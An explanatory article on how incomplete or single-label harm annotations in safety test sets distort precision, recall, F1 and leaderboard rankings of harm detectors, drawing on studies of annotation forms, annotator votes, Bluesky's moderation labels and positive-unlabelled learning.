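# Incomplete harm labels in safety datasets and how they distort the scoring of detectors

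## Harm categories and the scoring of detectors

A harm detector is a program that checks whether a text contains harmful material and usually identifies the kind, such as hate speech, threats, sexual content, fraud, or encouragement of self-harm. Online platforms run detectors on users' comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' questions and the chatbot's answers. Here, "post" means any of these texts. To find out how good a detector is, researchers run it on a test set, a collection of posts that already have labels, and count how often its output matches the labels.

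Many test sets record only one harm category per post, although a post can contain several. A detector that correctly finds an unrecorded harm loses marks, so its score understates its ability.

### Detectors and their category lists

Some detectors are moderation classifiers, which return a score for every category on a fixed list. OpenAI's has thirteen categories, among them "harassment/threatening" and "self-harm/intent", and a single "flagged" value that is true whenever any category is flagged. Guard models are language models specialised for screening another language model's inputs and outputs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares six of them, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, against its own much smaller model, which gives a safe/unsafe verdict alongside fourteen harm categories. A general-purpose language model can also detect harmful content from written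 instructions alone. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tests more than twenty in this role. Many of the labels used to score them also came from language models, because three models labelled the test posts and human experts were called in where all three disagreed.

Developers rarely agree on a list of harm categories. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation classifier for the Singapore government with six categories, some of them split into two levels of severity. SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, has 45 categories. To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues had to map every list to their own six categories, and the matches were only approximate. They mapped OpenAI's "hate/threatening" to both hate and violence, while Llama Guard 3's categories for privacy and elections had no equivalent and were not counted.

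Test sets also differ in whether they label each post with every harm category that applies (multi-label) or with exactly one (single-label). Dong and colleagues class ChineseHarm-Bench and STATE ToxiCN, two Chinese-language benchmarks, as single-label, and THOS, a dataset of hateful and offensive speech, as multi-label. New single-label datasets are still appearing, such as *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of texts and images in which every item outside the "safe core" gets exactly one of fifteen harm categories.

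### One post, three harms

In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a list of fourteen harm categories, adapted from OpenAI's 2023 usage policy, plus "none of the above". They find that the prompt "I hate my neighbor and want to harm him without getting caught" fits three of the fourteen: hateful or violent content, physical harm, and fraudulent or deceptive activity.

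They use the prompt to illustrate a problem with Q-A, a dataset of toxic questions that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) used to train and test a detector in *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*. Each training question in Q-A has six annotations, three from people and three from language models, but the paper's method assumes that only one category is correct.

Suppose the dataset labels the neighbour prompt only as hateful or violent content. The table shows how four imaginary detectors score, first against that label and then against all three harms.

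| What the detector reports | Against the one recorded label | Against all three harms |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or violent content | 1 right | 1 right, 2 missed |
| All three harms | 1 right, 2 wrong | 3 right |
| Physical harm | 1 wrong, 1 missed | 1 right, 2 missed |
| Hateful or violent content, malware | 1 right, 1 wrong | 1 right, 1 wrong, 2 missed |

The detector that reports all three harms makes no mistake, but the recorded label counts two of its detections as errors. The detector that reports physical harm has found a real harm but gets no credit. Reporting malware is an error, since the prompt has nothing to do with computers, but it gets the same result in the middle column as a correct report of physical harm. All of these are apparent false positives, detections that the dataset's labels count as wrong whether or not they are. Missing labels can also inflate a detector's score.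 The detector in the top row misses two of the three harms and still gets a perfect score.

### Precision, recall and F1

A detector makes one decision for each category on each post. If it reports a category that the labels contain, that is a true positive. If it reports one that the labels lack, that is a false positive. A category that the labels contain and the detector leaves out is a false negative, and one that both leave out is a true negative. With TP, FP and FN for the number of each:

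- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right. Recall is the share of the labelled harms that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. On the neighbour prompt, the detector that reports all three harms has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5 when the dataset records one label. When the dataset records all three, it scores 1 on every measure. The detector that reports only hateful or violent content has an F1 of 1 when the dataset records one label, but 0.5 when it records all three, because its recall drops to 1/3.

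(The literature is not always careful with these names. Kou and colleagues call a valid but unlabelled detection a "false negative" in their introduction and a "false positive" in the section after it. Only the second follows the definitions above.)

None of the formulas counts true negatives, because doing so would give a high score to a detector that reported nothing. On the neighbour prompt, such a detector would still agree with the single recorded label on thirteen of the fourteen harm categories, or 93 per cent of its decisions. Accuracy makes more sense when the detector must name exactly one category per post, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. It is then the share of questions on which the detector's answer matches the label. A missing label affects this score differently. A detector that answers "physical harm" to the neighbour prompt is marked wrong, and it cannot also name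 the category that the dataset recorded.

Most detectors produce scores between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a report. Tan and colleagues use 0.5, which is also the default in *Opir* (2026), a set of safety classifiers with its own evaluation software. Raising the threshold tends to increase precision and never increases recall. Some researchers therefore plot precision against recall over all thresholds and publish the area under the curve. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives areas that range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Using the area avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold, but every point on the curve still depends on the recorded labels.

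### Averaging over categories

A test set with fourteen categories yields fourteen F1 scores, but a leaderboard ranks detectors by a single score. Micro-averaging adds up TP, FP and FN over all categories and computes F1 from the totals. Macro-averaging computes F1 for each category and takes the unweighted mean.

- Micro-F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)
- Macro-F1 = (F1 of category 1 + … + F1 of category C) / C

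The micro-average depends mostly on common categories, while the macro-average gives every category the same weight. In Dong and colleagues' test set, 575 posts are labeled for insults and 34 for drug abuse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a micro-F1 of 0.79 on this set but a macro-F1 of only 0.54, because it did well on frequent harms such as insults and poorly on rare ones. *Opir*'s software also reports an average that weights each category by the number of posts labeled with it, so missing labels affect the weights too.

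How much a few missing labels change a detector's overall score depends on how F1 is averaged. In an invented test set with two categories, a detector has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives for insults, an F1 of 0.90. For drug abuse, the corresponding counts are 6, 2 and 2, an F1 of 0.75. If the dataset fails to record drug abuse in four of the six posts where the detector rightly found it, those four are counted as false positives, and the F1 for drug abuse falls to 0.33 even though the detector's output is unchanged. The micro-F1 falls only from 0.89 to 0.87, but the macro-F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.62.

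### Missing labels, wrong labels and honest disagreement

A good detector's output can differ from a test set's labels because a harm was not recorded, because the recorded label is wrong, or because reasonable people differ about the post. Each case is scored simply as a mismatch, so the score does not show which one occurred.

Kou and colleagues re-annotated Q-A so that each test question carries every applicable category, but at least one of the resulting labels is doubtful. One question they print assumes that one race is more intelligent than another. It is labeled as hateful or violent content, which is clearly right, and also as adult content, which is hard to explain. Their detector sensibly did not report adult content, but under these labels the omission counts as a false negative. Multi-label annotation can therefore fill in missing labels and still leave wrong ones in place.

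Annotators could easily disagree about the neighbour prompt. Kou and colleagues' definition of fraudulent or deceptive activity lists scams, fake activities, plagiarism, misinformation and spam. One careful annotator might say that wanting to escape punishment for an assault belongs in this category because it involves concealment, while another might say it doesn't because nobody is being defrauded. If a dataset settles such cases by majority vote, as Kou and colleagues' does, a category that four out of ten annotators saw in a post is marked absent, just like one that nobody saw.

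Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, propose a method for distinguishing annotation errors from legitimate variation. They work on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but expect the method to apply to other tasks. Annotators first explain each label they give, then judge in a second round whether each explanation supports its label. A label with a valid explanation counts as variation, even if other annotators chose differently, and a label without one counts as an error. GPT-4 did best among the automatic methods they tried for making the same distinction, but it did worse than people. The procedure cannot identify omitted harms, because an unrecorded harm has no label or explanation to check. Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators corrected for chance, also does not show by itself why two annotators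 differ.

Missing and wrong labels distort scores differently. A missing label on its own makes correct detections look like false positives and hides real misses. A wrong label penalises detectors that ignore it and rewards those that repeat the mistake. Single-label annotation tends to produce both faults at once, because a wrong label on a harmful post takes the only slot and leaves the actual harm unrecorded.

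### Why safe/unsafe verdicts mostly escape

Much published testing ignores harm categories and measures only whether detectors can tell safe posts from unsafe ones. Zaratiana and colleagues compare their seven guard models on nine test sets, and every headline score is an F1 for this binary classification. When Tan and colleagues test other developers' detectors, they count a post as reported unsafe if any category's score passes the threshold.

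Missing labels have little effect on a binary score. Let Y be the set of harms a post really contains and Z the set the dataset records. If omission is the only fault, every harm in Z is also in Y. The post is unsafe when Y is not empty, and the dataset treats it as unsafe when Z is not empty. As long as the dataset records at least one harm for every harmful post, these two conditions pick out the same posts, and no count in the binary score changes. The detector that reported only physical harm for the neighbour prompt failed completely when scored by category, but it is correct on the binary score, where reporting any harm is enough.

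A good binary score is a poor guide to how well a detector assigns harm categories. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) scored the same guard models on both tasks using GuardZoo, a test set they merged from nine others and relabelled under fifteen harm categories. Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, had an F1 of 80.2 per cent on unsafe posts, but a micro-F1 of 37.5 and a macro-F1 of 26.6 on the categories. Further training on GuardZoo's own data raised the three figures to 91.3, 71.8 and 70.5. Single-label annotation cannot explain the gap, because GuardZoo is multi-label and 35 per cent of its unsafe posts carry more than one category. Mo and colleagues attribute the weak initial category scores to the unfamiliar list of categories. Sorting harms is evidently harder than detecting them, even with fuller labels. Zaratiana and colleagues mention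 that sorting is useful for sending posts to the right policy and keeping audit logs.

Incomplete labels do not distort binary scores (safe or unsafe) as long as every harmful post has at least one recorded label. This condition fails when an annotator overlooks the only harm in a post, and it can also fail when a researcher translates labels from one category list to another. Tan and colleagues' six categories, for instance, do not include misinformation. A post might spread a false rumour about a politician and also insult her, in a single-label dataset that records only the misinformation. When a researcher translates that label into Tan and colleagues' categories, the post is left with no recorded harm. A detector that reports the insult then gets a false positive, even if it is scored only on whether the post is safe or unsafe.

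## How a dataset comes to record one harm per post

The simplest cause is an annotation form that accepts only one answer. In 2017 Davidson and colleagues published about 25,000 English-language tweets, each labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They defined the categories as mutually exclusive, so annotators had to choose one even for a racist tweet full of swear words, which would seem to be both hateful and offensive. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) reused some of these tweets in *Annotation Sensitivity* but dropped the rule, which they thought was too restrictive and too difficult for annotators.

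Whether the rule loses information depends on how the categories are defined. If "offensive language" means language that is offensive but not hateful, the racist tweet has only one correct label. But the labels are incomplete for testing a detector that applies the ordinary meaning of "offensive" and so reports both categories.

### Forced choice

A forced-choice form makes annotators pick one option even when several apply. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, use a mathematical model to describe the information lost this way. They study "judges", which are language models that rate the output of other models, and the human ratings that researchers use to check how well a judge performs.

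In their model an annotator reads the post and arrives at an answer set, which contains every option the annotator finds reasonable. (They call it a response set.) If the form accepts several answers, the annotator enters the whole set. If it accepts one, a selection step picks a member of the set and the rest is lost. Guerdan and colleagues write the selection step as a matrix F, with a column for each possible answer set and a row for each option. Each entry is the probability that an annotator who holds that set picks that option. If θ lists the share of annotators holding each set, and O the share picking each option, then

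O = Fθ

The full version is O = F(Eθ), where the matrix E allows for mistakes such as overlooking an option.

A post might contain harm A, harm B or both. An annotator who sees only A picks A, and one who sees only B picks B. Suppose annotators who see both pick A 70 per cent of the time. The table gives three groups of annotators and what the form records for each.

| What the annotators see | Pick A | Pick B | Actually see B |
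|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees both A and B | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| 70% see only A, 30% see only B | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 35% see only A, 15% see only B, 50% see both | 70% | 30% | 65% |

The recorded choices are identical, so we cannot use them to distinguish a post in which everyone sees two harms from one about which people disagree. Guerdan and colleagues show that whenever there are more possible answer sets than options, infinitely many distributions of answer sets fit the same recorded choices. With two harms as options there are three possible sets, and with fourteen there are 16,383.

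Hiring more annotators doesn't solve this, and it makes things worse if the dataset keeps only the majority choice. If every annotator sees both harm A and harm B and picks A 70 per cent of the time, the majority choice is A in 78 per cent of cases with a panel of three, 84 per cent with five, and 95 per cent with fifteen. A larger panel therefore makes the dataset more likely to omit B, even though every annotator saw it.

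One of the experiments uses Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity. This case differs slightly from a post with two harms, because "toxic" and "not toxic" are rival answers to one question, and an annotator who accepts both is unsure how to read the comment. The selection step works the same way, though. The human ratings are forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which answers each annotator would have accepted. They used a parameter β, the probability that someone who picked one answer would also have accepted the other, and repeated the analysis for a range of values. They took that range from language models that had answered both forced-choice forms and forms allowing more than one answer.

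The published version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of nine models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 per cent worse than the best judge available. In the August 2025 version, Mistral Small was the best of eight judges on Civil Comments but ranked seventh by agreement with forced-choice ratings, and the judge ranked first performed 30 per cent worse. The ranking may have changed between versions, as an illustration in the paper's code repository shows OpenAI's o3-mini as the best judge, ranked fourth under forced choice.

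Because the human answer sets are simulated, these figures show how much damage forced choice can do, but not how much it usually does. The selection step also differs between models, a finding that doesn't depend on simulation. In rating the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across the models. If people and detectors also break ties differently, a detector can find the same harms in a post as the annotators did and still disagree with the label.

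Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking annotators for answer sets from the start. Where forced-choice labels already exist, they suggest having annotators label a small sample in both formats and estimating F from the pairs. In their experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as knowing F exactly.

### Asking about harms together or apart

Annotators may give only one answer even when a form accepts several. Kern and colleagues had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, assigning each person at random to one of five versions of the form. Every version let annotators mark a tweet as both. They collected three annotations per tweet for each version, and the table shows the share of annotations that marked each category.

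| Version of the form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

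The one-screen form produced the fewest labels in both categories. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They point to survey research on "satisficing", in which people settle for a good-enough answer and stop considering the others. On a select-all form, an annotator who has ticked "offensive language" can feel finished, whereas an annotator who gets a separate question about hate speech has to answer it either way.

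Kern and colleagues treat none of the five versions as the truth, and more labels are not necessarily better labels, but if version D found all the hate speech, version A recorded only 80 per cent of it. Annotators in version D could not mark a tweet as merely offensive during the first half of the task, so some may have used the "hate speech" label instead. This can't fully explain the difference, because version E also produced more hate speech labels than version A, and its annotators had already labelled offensive language. The order of the questions also matters, since annotators marked hate speech a little less often when they had just judged the same tweet for offensive language (version C) than when hate speech came first (version B).

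The experiment shows that even multi-label annotation can leave harms unrecorded, and that asking a yes/no question for every category is safer, which means fourteen questions per post if there are fourteen categories. It does not measure what a one-answer form loses, because none of the five versions limited annotators to a single category.

Language models now do much of this work, as they did for Dong and colleagues' test set. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models, among them GPT-5.4 and Llama 4. They used 12 task designs, made by combining three choices:

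- The model labelled a tweet for both categories in one request, with either one first, or for each category in a separate request.
- It saw one tweet at a time or a batch of six.
- It gave labels alone or labels with a confidence score.

Each model labelled the tweets three times under each design. Repeating a design gave nearly the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. Changing the design while keeping the model and tweets the same lowered the median to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent, depending on the model and the design.

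The models reacted to the form differently from people. When one request asked for both labels, with offensive language first, the models marked 2.7 percentage points more tweets as offensive and 2.3 points more as hate speech, whereas Kern and colleagues' annotators had marked fewer of both when the questions shared a screen. Batches of six lowered the share marked offensive by 5.9 points, while for hate speech three models marked more and four marked fewer. Overall, the models were more sensitive to design than people were. The share of tweets they labelled had a standard deviation of between 5.6 and 5.7 points across task designs. Across the five human forms, it was 2.7 points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language.

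A developer who labels a test set with one model and one prompt can get stable labels that a different, equally reasonable prompt would not have produced, so running the same prompt again will not reveal the problem.

### Votes between annotators

Annotators can also record several harms in a post, and the dataset's creators can then remove most of them. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) contains 19,422 YouTube videos labelled by three groups: trained students acting as experts, GPT-4-Turbo, and crowdworkers. Each group could assign a video any number of six harm categories (information, hate and harassment, addictive, clickbait, sexual, and physical). For the ground truth, Jo and Wojcieszak kept only the categories on which groups agreed, requiring agreement from all three groups in one version and from two in the other.

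A hypothetical video with a sensational title blames an ethnic minority for a vaccine plot. The experts mark information harms and hate, GPT-4-Turbo marks information harms and clickbait, and the crowdworkers mark only hate. The two-group rule keeps information harms and hate but drops clickbait. The three-group rule drops every category, even though all three groups consider the video harmful. Jo and Wojcieszak confirm that a video the groups agree is harmful gets no ground-truth category unless they also agree on one.

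A vote does not remove labels evenly. If each group independently marks a harm with probability p, the harm survives the two-group rule with probability 3p² − 2p³ and the three-group rule with probability p³. For an obvious harm that each group marks 90 per cent of the time, these come to 97 and 73 per cent. For a subtle one that each group marks 30 per cent of the time, they come to 22 and 3 per cent. The obvious harm starts out three times as likely to be marked, and after the three-group vote it is 27 times as likely to be in the dataset. (Real groups are not independent, since they tend to miss the same things, so the true gap will usually be smaller.)

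Holding a vote makes sense because the crowdworkers often disagreed, and keeping every category that anyone marked would fill the dataset with wrong labels. Their agreement was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *MetaHarm* also includes each group's own labels, so its users can apply a different rule. When a dataset publishes only the result of the vote, its users can't recover the discarded labels.

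Some datasets use an expert instead of a vote to settle disagreements. In EDOS, a competition on detecting online sexism that ran as part of SemEval 2023, three annotators labelled each post and an expert decided when they disagreed. In *Incorrect Labels*, thalari (2022), a participant, asked on the competition's forum about a post whose writer was surprised that "they" had not stopped to rape some women. The post was labelled not sexist, but the participant argued that it belonged under threats, in the subcategory for inciting or encouraging harm. One of the organisers could not say why the annotators had decided as they did, but suggested that the post might be sarcastic, or might express a prejudice that some other group tends to threaten women. A post can treat rape lightly and smear an ethnic group at the same time, but the final label cannot record both, and a list of kinds of sexism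 does not include prejudice against the other group.

### Priority rules and platform labels

Some guidelines require annotators to choose the most serious harm, or the main one. Software can follow the same kind of rule. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes the labels that its moderation service attaches to posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the labels from 2025 in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. For images, a commercial classifier scores a long list of visual concepts, and a program called Automod turns the scores into labels. For sexual content, Automod checks for "porn" first, then "sexual", then "nudity".

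Most pornographic images contain nudity, but under this rule they are recorded only as porn. In Singh and colleagues' data, 7.4 million posts carry the porn label and only 271,000 carry the nudity label. Bluesky hides porn by default and shows nudity, so adding a nudity label to porn would not change what users see. But the missing labels are a problem for a researcher testing a nudity detector, because the detector would correctly flag many images that lack the nudity label.

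A fixed order of priority does have one advantage over an instruction to pick the "main" harm, which is that users of the dataset can tell which missing labels mean a harm is absent. If the program checked for porn before nudity and made no mistakes, an image labelled as nudity would not be porn, while an image labelled as porn might or might not contain nudity. Annotators who choose the main harm each apply their own order of priority, which nobody can reconstruct from the labels.

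A bigger weakness of platform labels as ground truth is that most harmful posts never get one. Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky. Two of them judged whether each post was safe under Bluesky's own policies, and a third settled disagreements. They found 27 unsafe posts, and Bluesky had labelled only 6 of them, or 22 per cent. The estimate is rough because there were so few unsafe posts, but even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from about 11 to 41 per cent, leaves most unsafe posts unlabelled. The labels that do exist are fairly reliable. In a separate sample of 1,000 labelled posts, the researchers agreed that 84 per cent were unsafe.

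Software applies Bluesky's labels for porn, nudity, self-harm and graphic images, usually within seconds. Labels for rudeness, threats and intolerance mostly depend on human moderators, who tend to see a post only after somebody reports it. Of the 27 unsafe posts, 10 contained the kinds of harm that software handles. Bluesky had labelled 6 of those 10 and none of the other 17.

Delays in labeling strengthen this pattern. Half of all "rude" labels arrive more than eight days after the post, and three quarters arrive more than a day after it. The median delay for "intolerant" labels is 13 days. Anyone who downloads posts and labels the day after publication will get nearly all the porn labels Bluesky will ever apply, but only a small part of the labels for insults and bigotry.

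Software also misses harms systematically. Singh and colleagues took 336 posts with automatic labels and found, for each one, the most similar post without a label. They ran Automod on these similar posts, and it flagged 47. They judged 36 of the remaining 289 to be unsafe. In 22 of the 36, the classifier had detected something relevant, but its score was below Automod's threshold. In the other 14, it had given high scores to concepts that Automod's rules don't use.

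Other platforms publish less. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public database, but Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found the entries were incomplete and contained little information about the posts. The database also covers only posts that a platform acted on, so a post that is not in it may be harmless, or the platform may have missed it.

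### Test items written for one category

Developers can write posts to order instead of collecting them. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) present a detector that answers yes/no questions about a text or an image, such as whether it promotes violence. To test it on unfamiliar policies, they drew up 52 narrow categories so that every text belongs to exactly one. A language model then wrote pairs of texts, one that fits a target category and one that fits only a neighbouring category. In one example, the target is physical violence and the neighbour is kidnapping. The detector is asked the same question about both texts and should answer yes for one and no for the other.

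This is the best case for disjoint categories. A detector cannot pass just by classifying a text as unsafe, because both texts are unsafe. Rare harms get as many test items as common ones, unlike in Dong and colleagues' test set. Every answer is also clearly right or wrong. The model that wrote the kidnapping text was instructed to leave out physical violence, and a second model checked the result, so the "no" label means that physical violence was checked for and not found. Missing labels for other categories don't affect the scores as long as the test doesn't cover those categories, but they would if another developer used the same texts to score a detector on all 52.

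The detector's training data is less protected against missing labels. Calvi and colleagues took most of it from public datasets and made "no" examples by pairing a harmful text with questions about categories it was not labeled with. If the source dataset records only one harm per post, a text paired with a question about an unrecorded harm can become a "no" example and teach the detector to overlook that harm. They used a language model to remove items whose labels looked wrong, including labels for single categories, which should catch some of these cases.

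Real posts fit a disjoint scheme when the categories are steps on a single scale, such as degrees of sexual explicitness, or when the definitions settle every overlap in advance. Posts that are short and have a single purpose, like much spam, may also fit. Most lists of harms mix what a post is about with what it does and whom it hurts, so their categories overlap. A threat can be racist, and a scam can involve stolen personal data. Kidnapping usually involves force, so it is easier to have someone write a description of a kidnapping without physical violence than to find one in real posts. In Mo and colleagues' GuardZoo, more than a third of the unsafe posts carry several categories. Singh and colleagues sorted Bluesky's labelled posts by content and found that many of the labels covered overlapping material.

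A test made of posts that each contain only one harm is a good way to find out whether a detector can tell two harms apart, but it gives little information about whether the detector finds the second harm in a post that has two.

### Which harm gets recorded

Labels don't go missing at random in any of the routes described here, so the recorded ones are not a fair sample of all the harms in the posts. Voting favours obvious harms over subtle ones, and Bluesky's system favours images that software can recognise over insults that someone has to report. Annotators forced to choose one harm probably pick the one that stands out most, since they have little reason to pass over it, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

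How salient a harm is depends on what else is in the post. Suppose again that annotators pick A over B 70 per cent of the time when a post contains both, and that 100 posts contain only A, 60 contain only B and 40 contain both. With one label per post, the dataset records A in 128 of the 140 posts that contain it, a labelling rate of 0.91. It records B in 72 of 100, a rate of 0.72. If the same number of labels had gone missing at random, both rates would be about 0.83.

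The posts that lose their B label are also atypical, because they all contain A. B appears without A in 60 per cent of the posts that contain B, but in 83 per cent of the posts labelled B.

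## What missing labels do to precision, recall and model rankings

Whether missing labels raise or lower a detector's score depends on which harms the annotators recorded and which harms the detector finds. Two formulas describe the effect for a single category, such as threats. They assume that every post labelled as a threat is one, but that some threats have no label.

*Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (Schultheis and Babbar, 2021) makes the same assumption about tagged documents, that the applied tags are correct but some correct tags are missing. An annotator has presumably thought about each tag they applied, but can't have considered each of the hundreds of thousands they left off. The assumption suits harm labels less well, because annotators sometimes apply a wrong one and the formulas ignore that error.

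### Two formulas for one category

Let P be the number of posts that contain a threat, R the number the detector reports as threats, and H the number of those reports that are correct. True precision is H/R and true recall is H/P.

The labelling rate e is the share of all threats that the dataset records, so the dataset has e × P recorded threats. Let e_D be the labelling rate among the threats that the detector found. The labels then confirm only e_D × H of its H correct reports. R stays the same, because the detector's output doesn't depend on the labels. It follows that

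- Measured precision = (e_D × H) / R = true precision × e_D
- Measured recall = (e_D × H) / (e × P) = true recall × e_D / e

Missing labels can't raise measured precision, because e_D, the share of the detector's correct hits that are labeled, is never above 1. Measured recall is too high if those hits are more likely to be labeled than the threats the detector misses, and too low if they are less likely. If annotators recorded threats at random, e_D equals e, the share of all threats that are labeled, on average. On average, measured recall is then correct and measured precision is the true precision multiplied by e.

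In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) reach the same conclusion about random recording. They survey machine learning on data in which some positive examples are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. With random recording, the labelled examples are a fair sample of all the positives, so the share of them that a detector finds is a fair estimate of its recall. There is no such sample of negatives, so nobody can tell how many of the unconfirmed reports are wrong. In *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, Saunders and Freitas (2022) review 51 papers from this field and also warn that many standard measures cannot be calculated exactly without complete labels.

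The labels alone don't determine e either. A dataset with 120 recorded threats might contain 120 threats or 200, so correcting the scores requires an estimate of e from another source.

### An example with 1,000 posts

In a test set of 1,000 posts, 200 contain threats and the dataset records 120 of them, so e is 0.6. A detector finds 160 of the 200 and raises 20 false alarms. The table shows its true scores, its scores if annotators recorded threats at random, and its scores if the detector and the annotators both tend to catch the salient threats.

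| | True | Random recording | Salient threats favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats in the labels | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Reports counted as right | 160 | 96 | 108 |
| Reports counted as wrong | 20 | 84 | 72 |
| Precision | 0.889 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.640 | 0.720 |

With random recording, 64 of the 84 apparent false positives are real threats. Someone who doesn't know this would conclude from the score that almost half of the detector's reports are wrong, when the actual share is one in nine.

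The last column has the more misleading recall. The detector misses 40 of the 200 threats, but only 12 of those 40 have labels, so it seems to miss a tenth of all threats when it actually misses a fifth.

The detector misses only 40 threats, so it catches at least 80 of the 120 recorded ones and could catch all of them. Its measured precision can therefore be anything from 0.44 to 0.67, and its measured recall anything from 0.67 to 1. Its F1 falls in every case, to between 0.53 and 0.80.

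Missing labels can also increase F1. Suppose a more conservative detector flags only the 100 most blatant threats, all of them labeled, and raises no false alarms. Its true recall is 0.50 and its true F1 is 0.667. Scored against the labels, its recall is 0.83 and its F1 is 0.91, higher than any score the better detector could get.

### Why detectors and annotators find the same harms

Bekker and Davis call the probability that a positive example gets a label, given its features, its "propensity score". The labelling rate e is the average propensity score of all the threats, and e_D is the average for the threats that the detector found. So e_D is higher than e whenever the detector is better at finding the kinds of threat that annotators tend to label.

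In most datasets, the harmful examples that lack labels are probably the ones that are harder to recognise. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) observes that most data in which only some positives are labelled has a selection bias, and that the labelled examples may be the more obvious ones. An explicit death threat, for example, is easier for both annotators and detectors to recognise than a remark about knowing where someone's children go to school.

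*Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, by whether an object was the most prominent thing in the image or present but less prominent. A neural network's internal representations of the two groups generally differed more than those of two randomly drawn groups, as they did for handbags. If a text model also represents less salient harms differently, its recall on recorded harms is a poor guide to its recall on unrecorded ones.

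A one-answer form can raise e_D even if salience does not affect what the detector finds. In the earlier example with harms A and B, the dataset recorded B in all 60 posts that contained only B and in 12 of the 40 that contained both, a labelling rate of 0.72. Suppose a detector finds B in all 60 of the B-only posts and in a random half of the mixed ones. It has 80 hits, of which about 66 are labelled, so its e_D is about 0.83. Its measured recall is about 0.92, but its true recall is 0.80.

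(The mathematical model that Schultheis and Babbar use excludes this case, because it requires labels to go missing independently of what else is in the document.)

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A detector built to catch veiled threats that annotators overlook will have an e_D below e, so its measured precision and recall will both be lower than their true values.

### The ceiling for a perfect detector

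Suppose that each harmful post contains L harms and the dataset records one. A perfect detector makes L reports for each harmful post and none for the others. With N harmful posts it makes N × L reports, and the labels confirm N of them, so its micro-averaged precision is

N / (N × L) = 1/L

If each post contains L harms but the dataset records only one, a perfect detector has a precision of 1/L, because the unrecorded harms it finds count as false positives. Its recall is 1, because it finds every recorded harm, and its micro-F1 is 2/(L + 1). With two harms per post, its precision is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. With three, the figures are 0.33 and 0.50.

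If the number of harms varies between posts, L is the average over the harmful posts and the result still holds. The validation and test sets that Kou and colleagues re-annotated have 24,034 labels on 15,063 items, or about 1.6 per item. If each item had kept only one label, a perfect detector's precision would be limited to 0.63.

The ceiling applies only to detectors that report every harm in a post. A detector that reports one harm per post, always the one the annotator picked, gets a precision of 1. The maximum score on a single-label test set is therefore still 1, and a developer who sees a rival detector reach 0.9 has no reason to suspect that a perfect detector would get 0.6.

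Measured precision has a separate ceiling for each category. A perfect detector finds every instance of a category, so e_D equals e and its measured precision is that category's labelling rate. If a dataset records 91 per cent of threats and 72 per cent of insults, the detector gets a precision of 0.91 for threats and 0.72 for insults. The lower score for insults comes from missing labels, but a reader of the results would think the detector needs more work there.

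### How rankings reverse

Missing labels make leaderboard scores wrong and can also change the rankings, because they lower some detectors' scores proportionally more than others. A detector that reports more harms has more reports that can be wrongly counted as false positives.

Suppose a dataset has 100 posts that each contain two harms, but only one harm per post is labeled. Model A correctly identifies both harms in every post. Model B correctly identifies one harm per post, and that harm is the labeled one in 80 posts.

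| | Reports | Confirmed by the labels | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.667 |

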